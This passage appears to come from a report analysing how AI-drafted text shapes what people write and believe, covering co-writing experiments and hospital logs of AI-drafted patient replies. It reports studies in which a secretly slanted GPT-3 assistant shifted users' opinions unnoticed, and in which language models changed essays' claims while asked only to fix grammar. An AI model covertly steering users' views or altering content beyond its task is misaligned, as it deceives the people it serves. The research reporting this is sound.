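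In the mobile email experiment, replies written with whole drafts were longer than typed replies, averaging 536 characters compared with 302. In Fu and colleagues' study, they were shorter, averaging 88 words compared with 116 for unaided writers, because GPT-3's drafts were only about 74 words long. In both studies, people given whole drafts sent messages closer to the length of those drafts. This is a difference in style, and someone can sincerely approve a longer or shorter version of what they meant to say.

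In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships*, Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues (2023) ran two experiments in which pairs of online workers discussed a policy question in a live chat. In the second, with 291 pairs, some pairs got suggested replies from Google's system, some got only positive suggestions ("I like it"), some got only negative ones ("No you are not") and some got none. The researchers' app picked the positive and negative replies at random from a list, regardless of the topic.

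Chats with negative suggestions were about a third of a standard deviation more negative in tone than chats with positive ones. The difference nearly vanished when the researchers left out messages sent by tapping a suggestion, so it came mainly from those messages and not from a change in the tone of what people typed.

Participants were randomly assigned their suggestions, so the groups should have had similar things to say. Some people must therefore have tapped replies that were warmer or colder than what they would have typed. They may still have read those replies. "I don't get it", another of the negative suggestions, is short and fits many conversations, and someone who was only mildly unsure might have found it close enough. Chats with Google's own suggestions weren't significantly more positive than chats with no suggestions.

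In the first experiment, with 219 pairs, tapped suggestions made up 14.3% of messages. Hohenstein and colleagues excluded six pairs who had mostly tapped suggestions and hadn't had a meaningful conversation. Excluding them was reasonable in a study of conversation, but it removed the people most likely to tap without reading. The experiment also found that when one person used more suggestions, the other person's own typed messages became more positive, so even a reply tapped with little thought can affect the response.

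### An assistant with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether suggestions can change what people think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences in an online discussion about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. The others had an assistant that suggested a continuation whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant, which ran on GPT-3, to argue that social media is good for society when helping one group and bad when helping the other.

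Independent judges then labelled each sentence. People given an assistant that favoured or criticised social media were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue for the same side as their assistant.

Later in the same session, participants answered a survey without the assistant. Among those who had written unaided, 35% said social media was good for society, compared with 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant. The critical assistant moved opinions by a similar amount in the other direction. Both shifts were about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is small for any one person but noticeable in a group.

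Few participants simply let the assistant write for them. On average, they wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and 25% jointly with the assistant, and accepted only 11.5% whole. One in four participants accepted nothing from the assistant. Judging by an edit log, most of these people would look like active, independent writers.

Most participants also didn't notice the slant, so they couldn't correct for it, however long they spent on the text. Only 30% said the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced when they opposed the participant's own view, and 10% said so when they supported it.

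Jakesch and colleagues checked whether haste could explain the results. They scored each post from −1 (social media is bad) to 1 (good) and compared the assisted groups with the unaided one. The assistant shifted scores by 0.29 on average and by 0.38 among people who finished in under 160 seconds. It still shifted them by 0.20 among people who took four to six minutes, which is ample time to write five sentences.

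Haste therefore seems to explain part of the effect on the writing, but even that is uncertain because the participants chose how long to take. Accepting suggestions saves typing, so people who accepted many would finish early even if they had considered each one. Wenker's experiment is a cleaner test of haste because it assigned the time limit at random. The group with the limit clicked on fewer suggestions, but their replies were slightly more positive overall. Time pressure may make people quicker to reject a suggested reply that doesn't fit and less inclined to tone down one that does.

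It isn't clear how the assistant changed people's minds. If its arguments had persuaded them, their posts should have moved closer to its view as they wrote, but the posts differed from the first sentence onwards. Jakesch and colleagues leave the question open, but suggest that people may partly infer their opinions from what they have just written.

### Agreement after the fact

These results show why asking people whether they really meant a message they sent unedited is of limited use. Of every 45 people who said that social media was good after using the favourable assistant, at least 10 would probably not have said so without it. All 45 may have been sincere, and their answers give no way to identify those who would have answered differently without the assistant.

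Asking people afterward what they used to think doesn't reliably reveal their earlier opinions. At the end of their study, Jakesch and colleagues asked participants whether they had believed, before taking part, that social media was good. The assistant had shifted these recalled opinions by 14% of a standard deviation, compared with about 20% for current opinions.

This also weakens the study's reassuring evidence that people chose suggestions they already agreed with. People accepted more suggestions when the assistant agreed with them, but the researchers identified their view from that same question at the end. Some people may have accepted many suggestions first and later remembered having already agreed with them.

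Suppose a draft reply to Dana apologises for the plumber's delay. The property manager hadn't thought she owed anyone an apology, but she reads the draft, decides it's fair and endorses it by sending it. If Dana later claims compensation and someone asks the manager whether she meant the apology, she can honestly say yes. Her answer is good evidence that she read the message and agreed with it, but poor evidence that she would have apologised without the draft.

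For many purposes, it matters only that the sender agrees with the message when sending it. Someone who signs a contract after reading it is bound by it, whoever suggested the terms. What the sender meant to say before seeing the suggestion matters when the message is evidence of what they independently thought, as in a reference for a former employee or a witness's account of an accident. It also matters to anyone who uses unchanged drafts to show that the software predicts what people want to say.

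The effect on opinions probably depends on the content. Many people have no firm view on whether social media is good for society, and the researchers deliberately made the assistant one-sided. A manager with a meeting in the calendar for Thursday is unlikely to start believing it is on Tuesday after reading a draft with the wrong day. The study also measured opinions only minutes after the writing, so it can't show how long the change lasted.

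Later work has mostly found similar effects. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) summarises a 2026 study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues in which biased autocomplete suggestions again shifted people's attitudes, often without their noticing. It also reports mixed findings on whether an assistant's bias passes into people's writing. One study found no transfer, which the paper attributes to the assistant's suggestions not being measurably biased. If that is right, everyday assistants may influence their users much less than the one-sided assistant in the 2023 experiment did.

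*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compares essays on whether money leads to happiness. People who relied heavily on a language model took different positions from people without access to one, and the paper concludes that the essays failed to convey the writers' real opinions. That conclusion is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it. The paper separates heavy users from people who used the model only for reference, and people without a strong opinion may be more inclined to let a model write for them. Some writers may also have come to agree with their essays, as happened when the topic was social media.

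The paper also found that when language models were asked to correct an essay's grammar, they changed some of its claims. This finding is more worrying for people who use AI only to tidy their writing, because they expect small corrections and have little reason to reread the argument.

### Drafts written by people

Drafts written by people also influence those who use them. Assistants write letters for their bosses to sign, and organisations keep templates for common replies. Jakesch and colleagues mention earlier research in which people's opinions shifted gradually as they wrote with a human partner.

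In Wenker's experiment, one group of employees chose from replies that colleagues had written, and another group saw AI suggestions. The first group accepted more suggestions (92.1% against 87.4%), so there is no sign that people resisted the human-written ones more. The tone of the suggestions also affected the replies. On a scale from −1 to 1 for positive tone, the human-written suggestions averaged 0.36 and the replies in that group averaged 0.47, while the AI suggestions averaged 0.55 and the replies 0.58. Nobody answered without suggestions, so the experiment can't show how far either set moved people from what they would have written alone.

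A secretary's draft can also influence the sender, so a letter sent unchanged has the same weakness as an unchanged AI draft as evidence of what the sender originally intended. People have long accepted this weakness in letters. That is a fair reply to anyone who treats influence as a special defect of AI drafts, but it doesn't make an unchanged AI draft better evidence of the sender's original intent.

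An organisation usually chooses its templates and can find out who wrote them, but a language model may favour an opinion that nobody chose. Jakesch and colleagues point out that users and even developers may not be able to see it. A popular model can also push millions of people's messages in the same direction, whereas a secretary's habits affect only one office's letters. In the mobile email experiment, replies to the same email were more alike in meaning when people used whole drafts than when they typed. If a hundred people send a regulator similar AI-drafted complaints, those aren't a hundred independent opinions, even if each person read and approved the text.

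## Hospital logs of AI-drafted replies to patients

Doctors and nurses who answer patients have more reason to check a draft than the paid participants in most experiments, because a wrong answer can harm someone. Many hospitals keep patient records in Epic's software, and since 2023 some have used it to draft replies to patients' messages. Hospitals publish more detail about the drafts than Google or Superhuman do. Several have reported how often staff used them, and a few have compared them with the messages staff sent.

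### What "start with draft" records

When a patient sends a message through the hospital's website, a small language model sorts it into one of four groups: general questions, test results, medications or paperwork. Each group has its own instructions for the reply. A larger model, GPT-4 in the early deployments, receives those instructions, the message and some details from the patient's record, such as age, allergies and medicines. It writes a draft, usually within a minute.

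The doctor sees the patient's message and the draft together and can click "start with draft", which opens a copy of the draft for editing, or "start blank reply". The Stanford study, *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024), counted a draft as used when someone clicked "start with draft".

Staff click to start from a draft before they edit it, so if they start from 20% of drafts, they could send anywhere from none to all of those unchanged. Counting clicks can also understate how much drafts influence replies, because a doctor can read a draft, choose a blank reply and write much the same thing.

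The messages themselves don't reliably show how closely doctors reviewed them either. At the University of California San Diego, the button also added the line "Part of the message was generated automatically and was reviewed and edited by", followed by the doctor's name. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) prints one draft that contained this line before any doctor had reviewed or edited it. Unless the doctor deletes the line, a patient who receives an unread draft is told that the doctor reviewed and edited it.

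### Use rates from 12% to 58%

Garcia and colleagues followed 162 doctors, nurses and pharmacists at Stanford for five weeks in July and August 2023. Their main figure is an average use rate of 20%. For each person, they calculated the share of replies that used the AI draft, counting only replies for which a draft was available, and then averaged the 162 rates. Someone who answered two messages therefore counts as much as someone who answered two hundred.

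The paper's other averages can be used to calculate the rate by message instead. On average, each person sent 59.4 replies with a draft available and started from the draft in 8.6 of them, or 14.5%. The two rates differ most for the stomach and liver doctors, whose average rate was 24% but who together used only about 8.5% of their drafts. Pharmacists had the highest average rate, 44%, but there were only eight of them, with about 17 such replies each, and their rate by message was 29%. Ten nurses in the stomach and liver clinics accounted for about a third of all the drafts used.

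Staff at nine Colorado clinics used 2,596 of 21,323 drafts (12%) between September 2023 and March 2024, according to *Utility of Artificial Intelligence–Generative Draft Replies to Patient Messages* (English, Laughlin and colleagues, 2024). The paper doesn't define "used", and its total includes every draft the software generated, even any for messages that nobody answered. If one in six drafts were for unanswered messages, Colorado's rate among answered messages would be 14.6%, almost the same as Stanford's 14.5%. A table of early studies in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) lists 9,621 drafts generated at Stanford, but that figure is the number of answered messages that had a draft.

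New York University's hospitals studied more than 55,000 patient messages from October 2023 to August 2024. Staff clicked "start with draft" 19.4% of the times they were shown a draft, according to NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes this as about a fifth of providers, but the figure is a share of drafts, not a share of providers.

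| Deployment | Period | What counts as use | Counted out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford | July–August 2023 | Click on "start with draft" | Replies with a draft available | 20% (average of individual rates); 14.5% by message |
| Colorado | September 2023–March 2024 | Not defined | Drafts generated | 12% |
| Wisconsin, doctors | April–December 2023 | Draft sent after any editing | Drafts generated | 17.5% |
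| Wisconsin, nurses added | December 2023–February 2024 | Draft sent after any editing | Drafts generated | 35.8% |
| New York | October 2023–August 2024 | Click on "start with draft" | Cases with a draft shown | 19.4% |
| Groningen | March–June 2024 | Click to start with the draft | Replies sent | 58% |

The Wisconsin figures come from Afshar and colleagues, who also compared the drafts with the sent messages. Doctors sent only 2.6% of all drafts with little or no editing. Of the 1,327 drafts they used, 623 (47%) scored below two thirds on the scale where 1 means no change. Almost half of the "used" drafts were therefore substantially different when sent, which the use rate alone doesn't show.

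The Wisconsin hospital also changed the drafting instructions partway through. Doctors seemed to like the new drafts better, since the share they marked with a thumbs-down fell from 12.0% to 8.2%. But the share they used also fell, from 20.0% to 14.7%. Afshar and colleagues suggest that doctors may have decided early on how useful the drafts were, and that their opinions and habits were slow to change when the drafts improved. If so, the later use rate partly reflects what doctors thought of the earlier drafts.

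The rate rose to 35.8% only after the hospital added 17 nurses and gave more training. The published total doesn't separate nurses from doctors, so the rise may reflect who was answering more than how they checked the drafts. In Colorado, nurses were also much more positive about the drafts than doctors were. Eleven of 12 nurses said the drafts helped them reply faster, compared with 20 of 43 doctors and other senior clinicians. English and colleagues suggest this could be because doctors get the more complicated messages.

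However, nurses and support staff don't always use more drafts. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) covers 323 staff in 13 specialties and reports an average use rate of 38%, with clinicians at 43% and scheduling staff at 33%. A hospital could raise or lower its overall rate by choosing which staff get the tool.

These low rates don't prove that staff check drafts strictly. Staff who use one draft in five may have read and rejected the other four, or they may have ignored them. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) gives some evidence of choice, because its automated check counted 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded one. But a doctor who always starts with a blank reply also leaves drafts unused, without rejecting any particular one.

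### Groningen: 529 clicks and 227 drafts kept

The highest rate in the table comes from the university hospital in Groningen, the Netherlands. From March to June 2024, 100 doctors there, in 14 specialties, sent 919 replies. They started 529 from the draft, or 58%, and 390 from a blank reply.

Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues then compared the sent messages with the drafts and found a word match of less than 10%, by their measure, in 302 of the 529 replies. In the other 227, which are 43% of the drafts started and about 25% of all replies, the doctor kept at least a tenth of the draft. The headline figure of 58% therefore falls to about 25% under a fairly undemanding definition of use, which a reply could meet even if the doctor rewrote most of the draft.

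The two figures also differ between departments, and not always in the same direction. Orthopaedic doctors started all 27 of their replies from the draft but kept at least a tenth of it in only 41% of them. Kidney specialists started from the draft in 44% of replies and kept at least a tenth of it in 67% of those. Orthopaedic doctors may have clicked to start from the draft mainly because that was how they usually opened a reply.

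The model had instructions not to give medical advice, because the hospital wanted to comply with European rules on medical devices. Patients often ask for medical advice, so a doctor might replace nearly all of a polite but empty draft. Such heavy rewriting doesn't mean the doctor found a mistake.

The system didn't let doctors send a draft immediately, so no one could send one with a single careless click. Hospital policy also required doctors to review every message. Neither rule shows how closely a doctor read a draft after opening it. The paper says that doctors reviewed and edited all the drafts, but the hospital logged only clicks, times and texts.

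### Two similarity scores that disagree

The figure of 227 depends on a score called BLEU-1. For many replies, that score is hard to reconcile with ROUGE-1, a second score the researchers used.

Both scores count shared words. Suppose the property manager shortens the 16-word draft to Dana about the plumber and sends "Hi Dana, the plumber will come on Thursday at 10." Nine of those ten words are also in the draft. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret ROUGE-1 as the share of the draft's words that remain in the sent message, which here is 9/16, or 0.56.

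BLEU-1 starts from the other end, with the share of the sent words that come from the draft. Here that is 9/10. On its own, this share would reward very short messages, since a reply that just said "Hi" would score a perfect 1. BLEU therefore multiplies it by a penalty whenever the text being scored is shorter than the text it is compared with:

penalty = e^(1 − r/c),

where r is the number of words in the draft and c the number in the sent message. For Dana's message the penalty is e^(1 − 16/10), or 0.55, and BLEU-1 is 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.49.

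In the group of 302 replies that supposedly matched the draft by less than 10%, the median BLEU-1 was 0.01, but the median ROUGE-1 was 0.58. These scores conflict, since the first implies that doctors kept almost none of the draft's words and the second that they kept more than half. The doctors' messages were shorter than the drafts, with a median of 37 words compared with 50, so BLEU's penalty for short text probably explains the discrepancy.

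BLEU's brevity penalty is too weak to explain a BLEU-1 score of 0.01. For a 37-word reply based on a 50-word draft, the penalty is 0.70. Keeping 58% of the draft means keeping 29 words, which make up 78% of the reply. BLEU-1 should then be about 0.78 × 0.70 = 0.55.

The ROUGE-1 and BLEU-1 scores conflict even though medians of different scores can come from different messages. At least half of the 302 replies scored 0.58 or more on ROUGE-1, and all 302 scored under 0.1 on BLEU-1, so at least half had both scores. A short reply can't have both, because it needs at least 29 words to keep 58% of a 50-word draft, and at 29 words BLEU-1's penalty for short replies only lowers the score to 0.48. A long reply could have both only if the doctor added enough new text to make it almost six times as long as the draft. Swapping the draft and the reply in either score does little to resolve the conflict,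 because half the replies would still have to be far shorter or far longer than the typical 37 words.

Perhaps the software was scoring phrases as well as single words. The researchers used NLTK, a programming toolkit whose BLEU function counts matching runs of up to four words by default. Someone who reworks every sentence can keep many of a draft's words but few of its four-word runs, and would then score close to zero.

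If the ROUGE-1 scores are right, the figure of 25% is too low. At least 151 of the 302 replies would have kept more than half of the draft's words, and adding them to the 227 gives 378, or 41% of all replies. Two answers to the same question will share some words by chance, but replies that doctors started from a blank message had a median ROUGE-1 of only 0.16, so chance doesn't explain a score of 0.58.

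The paper's third measure, "words adjusted", is the difference in length between the draft and the sent message, as a percentage of the draft's length. The median for the 227 replies was 18%. The measure doesn't count edits, so a doctor who replaced every word of a 50-word draft with 50 others would score 0%. The two similarity scores also miss synonyms and paraphrases, as Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues acknowledge, so a doctor who keeps the draft's meaning but puts it in her own words looks as if she rejected it.

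### What reading time adds

Epic's logs also record when the doctor last opened the patient's message, when she started a reply and when she sent it. In Groningen, doctors who kept at least a tenth of the draft took a median of 53 seconds before starting the reply, compared with 34 seconds for doctors who started with a blank reply. The extra 19 seconds would be enough to read a 50-word draft once at roughly four words a second, with about six seconds left over.

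That fits with doctors reading the drafts they chose, but it doesn't show that they did, because the doctors decided when to use a draft. They may have chosen drafts for messages that took longer to read anyway. A reply started from blank may also be quick because the doctor already knew the answer and never looked at the draft.

The reading time in the Groningen figures is harder to interpret because it barely changed with the length of the draft. Among the 227 replies, doctors took 56 seconds to start when the draft was short, 53 when it was medium and 55 when it was long. The short drafts had a median of 34 words and the long ones 100, so reading a long draft in full should have taken about 16 seconds more. Either doctors skimmed the long drafts before choosing them, or they did part of the reading afterwards.

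The writing times suggest that they did at least some of the reading after the click. The median time from click to send was 43 seconds for short messages and 145 for long ones, though longer messages also need more typing. The time before the click is therefore a poor limit on how much someone read. The total time from opening the message to sending the reply is a safer limit. In Groningen it was typically 153 seconds for drafts that doctors kept, which is ample for reading both texts. The fastest quarter of these replies took 85 seconds or less, and someone could read about 340 words in 85 seconds. Median times can't rule out the most worrying case, in which a few drafts were sent after two seconds.

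The San Diego data allow a better comparison because the order in which doctors got the drafts was random. Of 52 doctors who volunteered in the summer of 2023, 25 received drafts immediately and 27 received them three weeks later. Another 70 doctors who hadn't volunteered served as a second comparison group. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts increased reading time by 21.8% and reply length by 17.9%, but didn't significantly change writing time.

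The increase in reading time is large as a percentage but small in seconds. In the group that got drafts first, the median rose from 26 seconds to 31. Five seconds is enough to read about 20 words, and two drafts that Tai-Seale and colleagues print have 103 and 160 words. If those lengths are close to typical, doctors usually can't have read the whole draft before starting their reply, unless they spent less time on the patient's message. Some messages had no draft, which also keeps the median down.

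Even those five seconds may not all be due to the drafts. In the waiting group, the median rose from 25 seconds to 29 before those doctors had any drafts to read. Among doctors who hadn't volunteered, it rose by only one second over the same period. Volunteers may have become a little more careful just because they were taking part. The 21.8% estimate accounts for differences between the groups and changes over time, but its uncertainty range is wide, from 5.2% to 41.0%.

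The longer replies are firmer evidence that the drafts changed what doctors sent. As in the experiments, people with access to drafts wrote differently from people without them. It is still unclear whether doctors read and agreed with the extra sentences or just left them in.

At Stanford, neither reading nor writing time changed significantly, but staff who answered surveys before and after the trial reported less mental load. Their average score fell from 61 to 47 on a scale from 0 to 100, though fewer than half of the staff completed both surveys. Editing a draft may be less tiring than writing one. It may also be less tiring to approve an answer than to work one out, and neither the surveys nor the times can separate these explanations.

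The NYU researchers estimated that reading a draft adds 135% to the time needed to read the patient's message alone, according to TechTarget. They also said it was hard to know whether staff read the drafts they didn't use. Staff had good reason to skip them, because using a draft saved little time. Replies that started from a draft took a median of 331 seconds, compared with 355 for the others. If each used draft saves 24 seconds and staff use 19.4% of them, the average saving is under five seconds per message. Someone who also spent more than about six seconds reading each unused draft would lose time overall. The sensible way to save time is therefore to glance at a draft and decide quickly, but hospitals want staff to review drafts carefully.

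Doctors can also lose time correcting the drafts they use. Doctors who work with Burdick, a researcher quoted in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), say that drafts save them about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. Burdick thinks that a doctor who has to change three quarters of a draft may take longer than if they had written the reply from scratch. So a reply may be slow because the doctor reviewed the draft carefully, because the draft was bad, or both.

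Even a long reading time can't confirm that a doctor checked a draft properly, so it would help to know what else she looked at. San Diego's access log timestamps each action in the patient's record. Researchers could use a log like that to see whether the doctor opened a blood test result before sending a message about it. Opening the result wouldn't prove that she noticed a wrong number in the draft, which is why researchers plant errors.

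### Newer models

It isn't clear whether doctors use more of the drafts now that the models are better. Most of the published rates are from 2023 and 2024, when the hospitals were using GPT-4, and trends differ between hospitals. At NYU, use rose from 12% to about 20% over ten months as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. In Wisconsin, use was lower when the drafts were better liked, until the nurses joined.

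*AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a much larger study from Columbia University's medical centre, published in 2026. The researchers analysed 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians between March 2023 and May 2025. After the drafting tool arrived in December 2024, patients waited 8.6% longer for a reply on average, but the wait was 29.5% shorter when clinicians used the tool for a reply.

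The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because clinicians probably use drafts for questions they can answer quickly anyway. The wait for a reply is also a poor measure of how closely clinicians check drafts. It includes all the hours before anyone opens the message, so an extra minute spent checking the draft would barely change the total.

In another 2026 study, summarised by Xi (2026) in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, messages involving clinical interpretation took doctors the most time each, but edits about scheduling took the most time in total because they were so frequent. A hospital that counts edits would therefore mainly be counting those about scheduling.

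There is better evidence that doctors want to change newer models' drafts less. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, October 2026) reported a test with 51 messages from cancer patients. Six clinicians rated drafts without knowing which system had written them. Epic's drafts averaged 2.95 out of 5 for quality, while drafts from the hospital's own systems averaged 4.27 with GPT-4.1 and 4.39 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On a four-point scale of how much editing the drafts seemed to need, Epic's averaged 2.38 and the others 1.46 and 1.41.

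These were opinions about old messages, and nobody sent the replies or measured editing time. If the same difference appeared in daily use, more drafts would go out unchanged for that reason alone. In Wisconsin, doctors sent 4 of 778 used drafts exactly as written under the old instructions (0.5%) and 14 of 549 under the new ones (2.6%). That is an increase of only ten drafts, which could come from one doctor who stopped reading them or from ten more drafts that needed no changes.

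## What the used, discarded and edited drafts contained

Hospital logs record which drafts staff used and how much they changed them, but researchers have to examine the drafts to find out whether the used ones were better than the others and whether the changes corrected anything.

### Errors in used and discarded drafts

For *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, a Stanford team sampled 1,570 drafts from October 2024 to January 2025. A language model checked each draft for 59 kinds of error, from a wrong name in the greeting to a failure to send a patient with worrying symptoms for urgent care. The team also gave the model up to five earlier replies to similar questions as examples of how the hospital's clinicians usually answer.

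The 132 used drafts contained 36 errors (0.27 per draft), and the 1,438 discarded drafts contained 989 (0.69 per draft). If clinicians had chosen drafts without regard to their content, the two rates should have been about the same.

The gap is probably too large to be due to chance, even though errors cluster within drafts. The checker found errors in 307 drafts, with an average of 3.3 in each, so the 36 errors in used drafts probably came from about 11 of them. A random choice of 132 drafts would have included about 26 with errors.

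This is good evidence that clinicians use better drafts more often, but they may have decided based on the type of question rather than the quality of the draft. A nurse might use drafts for questions about appointments and write her own replies to questions about symptoms, without reading the drafts first. Drafts about appointments probably contain fewer errors, so the drafts she used would look better than the ones she discarded. The Stanford comparison doesn't separate easy questions from hard ones.

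Incomplete answers, another patient's data and wrong names were all less common in the used drafts. Wrong names have little to do with how hard the question is, so their lower rate suggests that some clinicians read the drafts before deciding whether to use them. However, that rate was only 2.3 percentage points lower, a difference of about three drafts at most.

Some subtler errors were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failures to send a patient for urgent care or to explain what to do if symptoms got worse. This would be expected if clinicians notice incorrect statements more easily than omissions. But the largest difference was 1.1 percentage points, which could come from one or two drafts.

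The checker made many mistakes. A physician reviewed 100 of the drafts and identified 102 errors. The checker found 59 of these, a recall of 58%. It also flagged another 75 errors that the physician had not identified, so its precision was 44%.

If 56% of the checker's 1,025 reported errors were false, it raised about 0.37 false alarms per draft. The used drafts averaged only 0.27 reported errors of any kind, so clinicians must have been less likely to use drafts with false alarms. Perhaps harder questions produce more false alarms. Or the checker may have been partly measuring style, since it had been given the clinicians' earlier replies and it found communication problems in 32 of the 100 drafts, while the physician found them in 16.

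Style affects which drafts people use. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), which analyses the New York logs, found that doctors favoured shorter drafts and support staff favoured more empathetic ones. A doctor and a receptionist could therefore read the same accurate draft with equal care and make different choices.

The physician found at least one error in 57 of the 100 drafts. This isn't the error rate for all of Stanford's drafts, because the team had aimed for equal numbers with and without a reported error, whereas the checker flagged errors in only 20% of the full 1,570. Errors still seem common, since the checker had flagged 36 of the 100 and the physician must therefore have found errors in at least 21 of the 64 that it passed.

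All these figures describe drafts, not the messages that patients received. A doctor may correct a wrong name in a draft before sending it, and the comparison doesn't count errors in the final replies. In the formula for the sent-as-is rate, choosing better drafts lowers q, the share of chosen drafts with an error, but doesn't show d, the chance that a reviewer corrects an error in a chosen draft.

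### Edits that don't correct the draft

Edits don't reliably supply the missing evidence about d, because many of them change things the software couldn't have got right. In *Actionable Feedback*, Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026) analysed 30,000 clinic notes that software had drafted from recordings of visits and clinicians had then edited. They estimate that more than 45% of the notes contained at least one edit that the software's inputs didn't support. Several of the researchers work at or interned with Abridge, which sells such software.

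A language model labelled 57% of the notes as containing an unsupported edit. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 20 and confirmed 80%, which gives an estimate of 45.6% (57% × 80%). Because the sample was so small, the true confirmation rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, which would put the estimate between 32% and 54%. The estimate also leaves out any unsupported edits that the model missed.

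Jeong and colleagues classify each edit by whether it changes the medical content (clinical or non-clinical), whether the software's inputs support the change (grounded or ungrounded), and whether it reflects what clinicians in general would want or one person's habits (global or personal).

Suppose software drafts this message to a patient: "Hello Sam, your ferritin is low. Take one iron tablet every day. We will repeat the blood test in three months." The record it used contains the test result and a prescription for one tablet every other day.

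| Kind of edit | Example | Reason for the label |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical | "three months" becomes "six weeks" | Changes the medical plan |
| Non-clinical | "Hello Sam" becomes "Dear Sam" | Leaves the medical content alone |
| Grounded | "every day" becomes "every other day" | The prescription is in the record |
| Ungrounded | Adds "Take it with food, since you told me on the phone that it upsets your stomach" | The phone call is not in the record |
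| Global | "ferritin" becomes "iron level" | Most clinicians would want the patient to understand |
| Personal | Turns the instructions into a bulleted list | This doctor likes lists |

One edit can have several labels. Correcting the dose is clinical and grounded, and probably global too. An ungrounded edit can still be right. The advice about food may be the most useful sentence in the message, but adding it doesn't show that the software made a mistake, because the software had no access to the phone call.

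The edit also doesn't show that the doctor checked the rest of the message. She could add the advice about food because she remembers the call, but leave the wrong dose in the sentence before it. The log would record a thoughtful, substantial edit even though the message told Sam to take twice as many tablets as prescribed.

Sorting edits automatically is hard, especially where taste is involved. Jeong and colleagues tested their labelling model on simulated edits to hospital discharge summaries. It agreed with experts on whether an edit was clinical in 75% of cases and on whether it was grounded in about 78%. For global and personal edits, agreement was 52%, close to chance, and the experts were unanimous on only 64% of those edits. It would therefore be difficult to estimate s, the chance of a change unconnected with errors, by using software to sort the edits in a log.

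The researchers also trained three small models on the simulated edits, treating every edit as a correction. The models' summaries then resembled clinicians' more closely but made more claims that the patient's notes didn't support. On a five-point accuracy scale, one model's score fell from 3.39 to 1.94. Removing the ungrounded edits from the training data largely prevented this. Clinicians add details from their own knowledge, and the models had apparently learned to add similar details without having that knowledge.

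### Clinic notes drafted from recordings

Clinic notes are a useful comparison with messages because the doctor heard the conversation that the software summarises, so she already knows much of what she needs to check the draft.

In a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, 31 doctors used software to draft 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the vendor's editing figures for 960 of them. Doctors left 143 of these notes (14.9%) unedited and changed a median of 9.0% of the words. Averages for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%.

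The vendor calculated these percentages by dividing the number of words added, replaced and deleted by the number of words in the final note. If a doctor only deletes words, cutting a 200-word draft to 100, the note counts as 100% changed, although every word left in it came from the draft.

The doctors also rated 356 drafts and reported at least one fault in 32% of them. They judged that 19 drafts (5.3%) had a fault that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected. One draft wrongly stated that the patient had diabetes, and another told a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin, which wasn't the doctor's plan.

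Doctors edited 85% of the 960 notes. If these notes had faults about as often as the rated ones, that was more than enough editing to have corrected every faulty note, but the doctors could also have changed only the wording and missed the faults. Taylor and colleagues didn't match the ratings to the edits, so it isn't known whether the 143 unedited notes were accurate.

Editing can be only loosely connected to faults. The ear, nose and throat doctors reported no faults in the 26 drafts they rated, but they changed a median of 34.4% of the words in the 21 notes with editing figures. That was about four times as much as the family doctors, who did report faults. Only three ear, nose and throat doctors took part, and the rated drafts and the notes with editing figures may not overlap, but these doctors probably had reasons to edit that the ratings didn't cover, such as a preferred layout.

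The range between doctors is also hard to interpret. A doctor who changes 1.9% of a 300-word note changes about six words, which is enough to correct a dose or delete a false diagnosis but not to rewrite the note in her own style. A doctor who changes 69.3% rewrites most of the note, but could still overlook a wrong date in the part she keeps.

*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) reports a similar split, with a cluster of 28 "high-intensity editors" (13.5%) who probably restructured whole drafts. When a few people do so much of the editing, one person's absence can change a hospital's average.

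Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking the share of unedited notes over time, since a rise could be an early sign that doctors are becoming less vigilant. Following the same doctor for a year is better than comparing two doctors, because her taste in wording probably changes little. But the share would also rise if the software improved, so the hospital would need to keep rating the quality of a sample of drafts.

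### What clinicians change, and why

The content of the edits is more informative than their number. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) examined 713 edited passages from 200 notes at the University of California, Irvine. Of these passages, 40.0% involved tests and procedures, 30.3% symptoms, 27.3% medications and 25.9% diagnoses. Clinicians changed terminology in 11.6% and tone or certainty in 7.2%. A passage could fall into more than one group.

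This is some reassurance that clinicians pay attention to medical content as well as wording. But the researchers looked only at notes that clinicians had edited and didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct. For example, changing "epilepsy" to "refractory focal epilepsy" makes the diagnosis more specific but doesn't correct an error.

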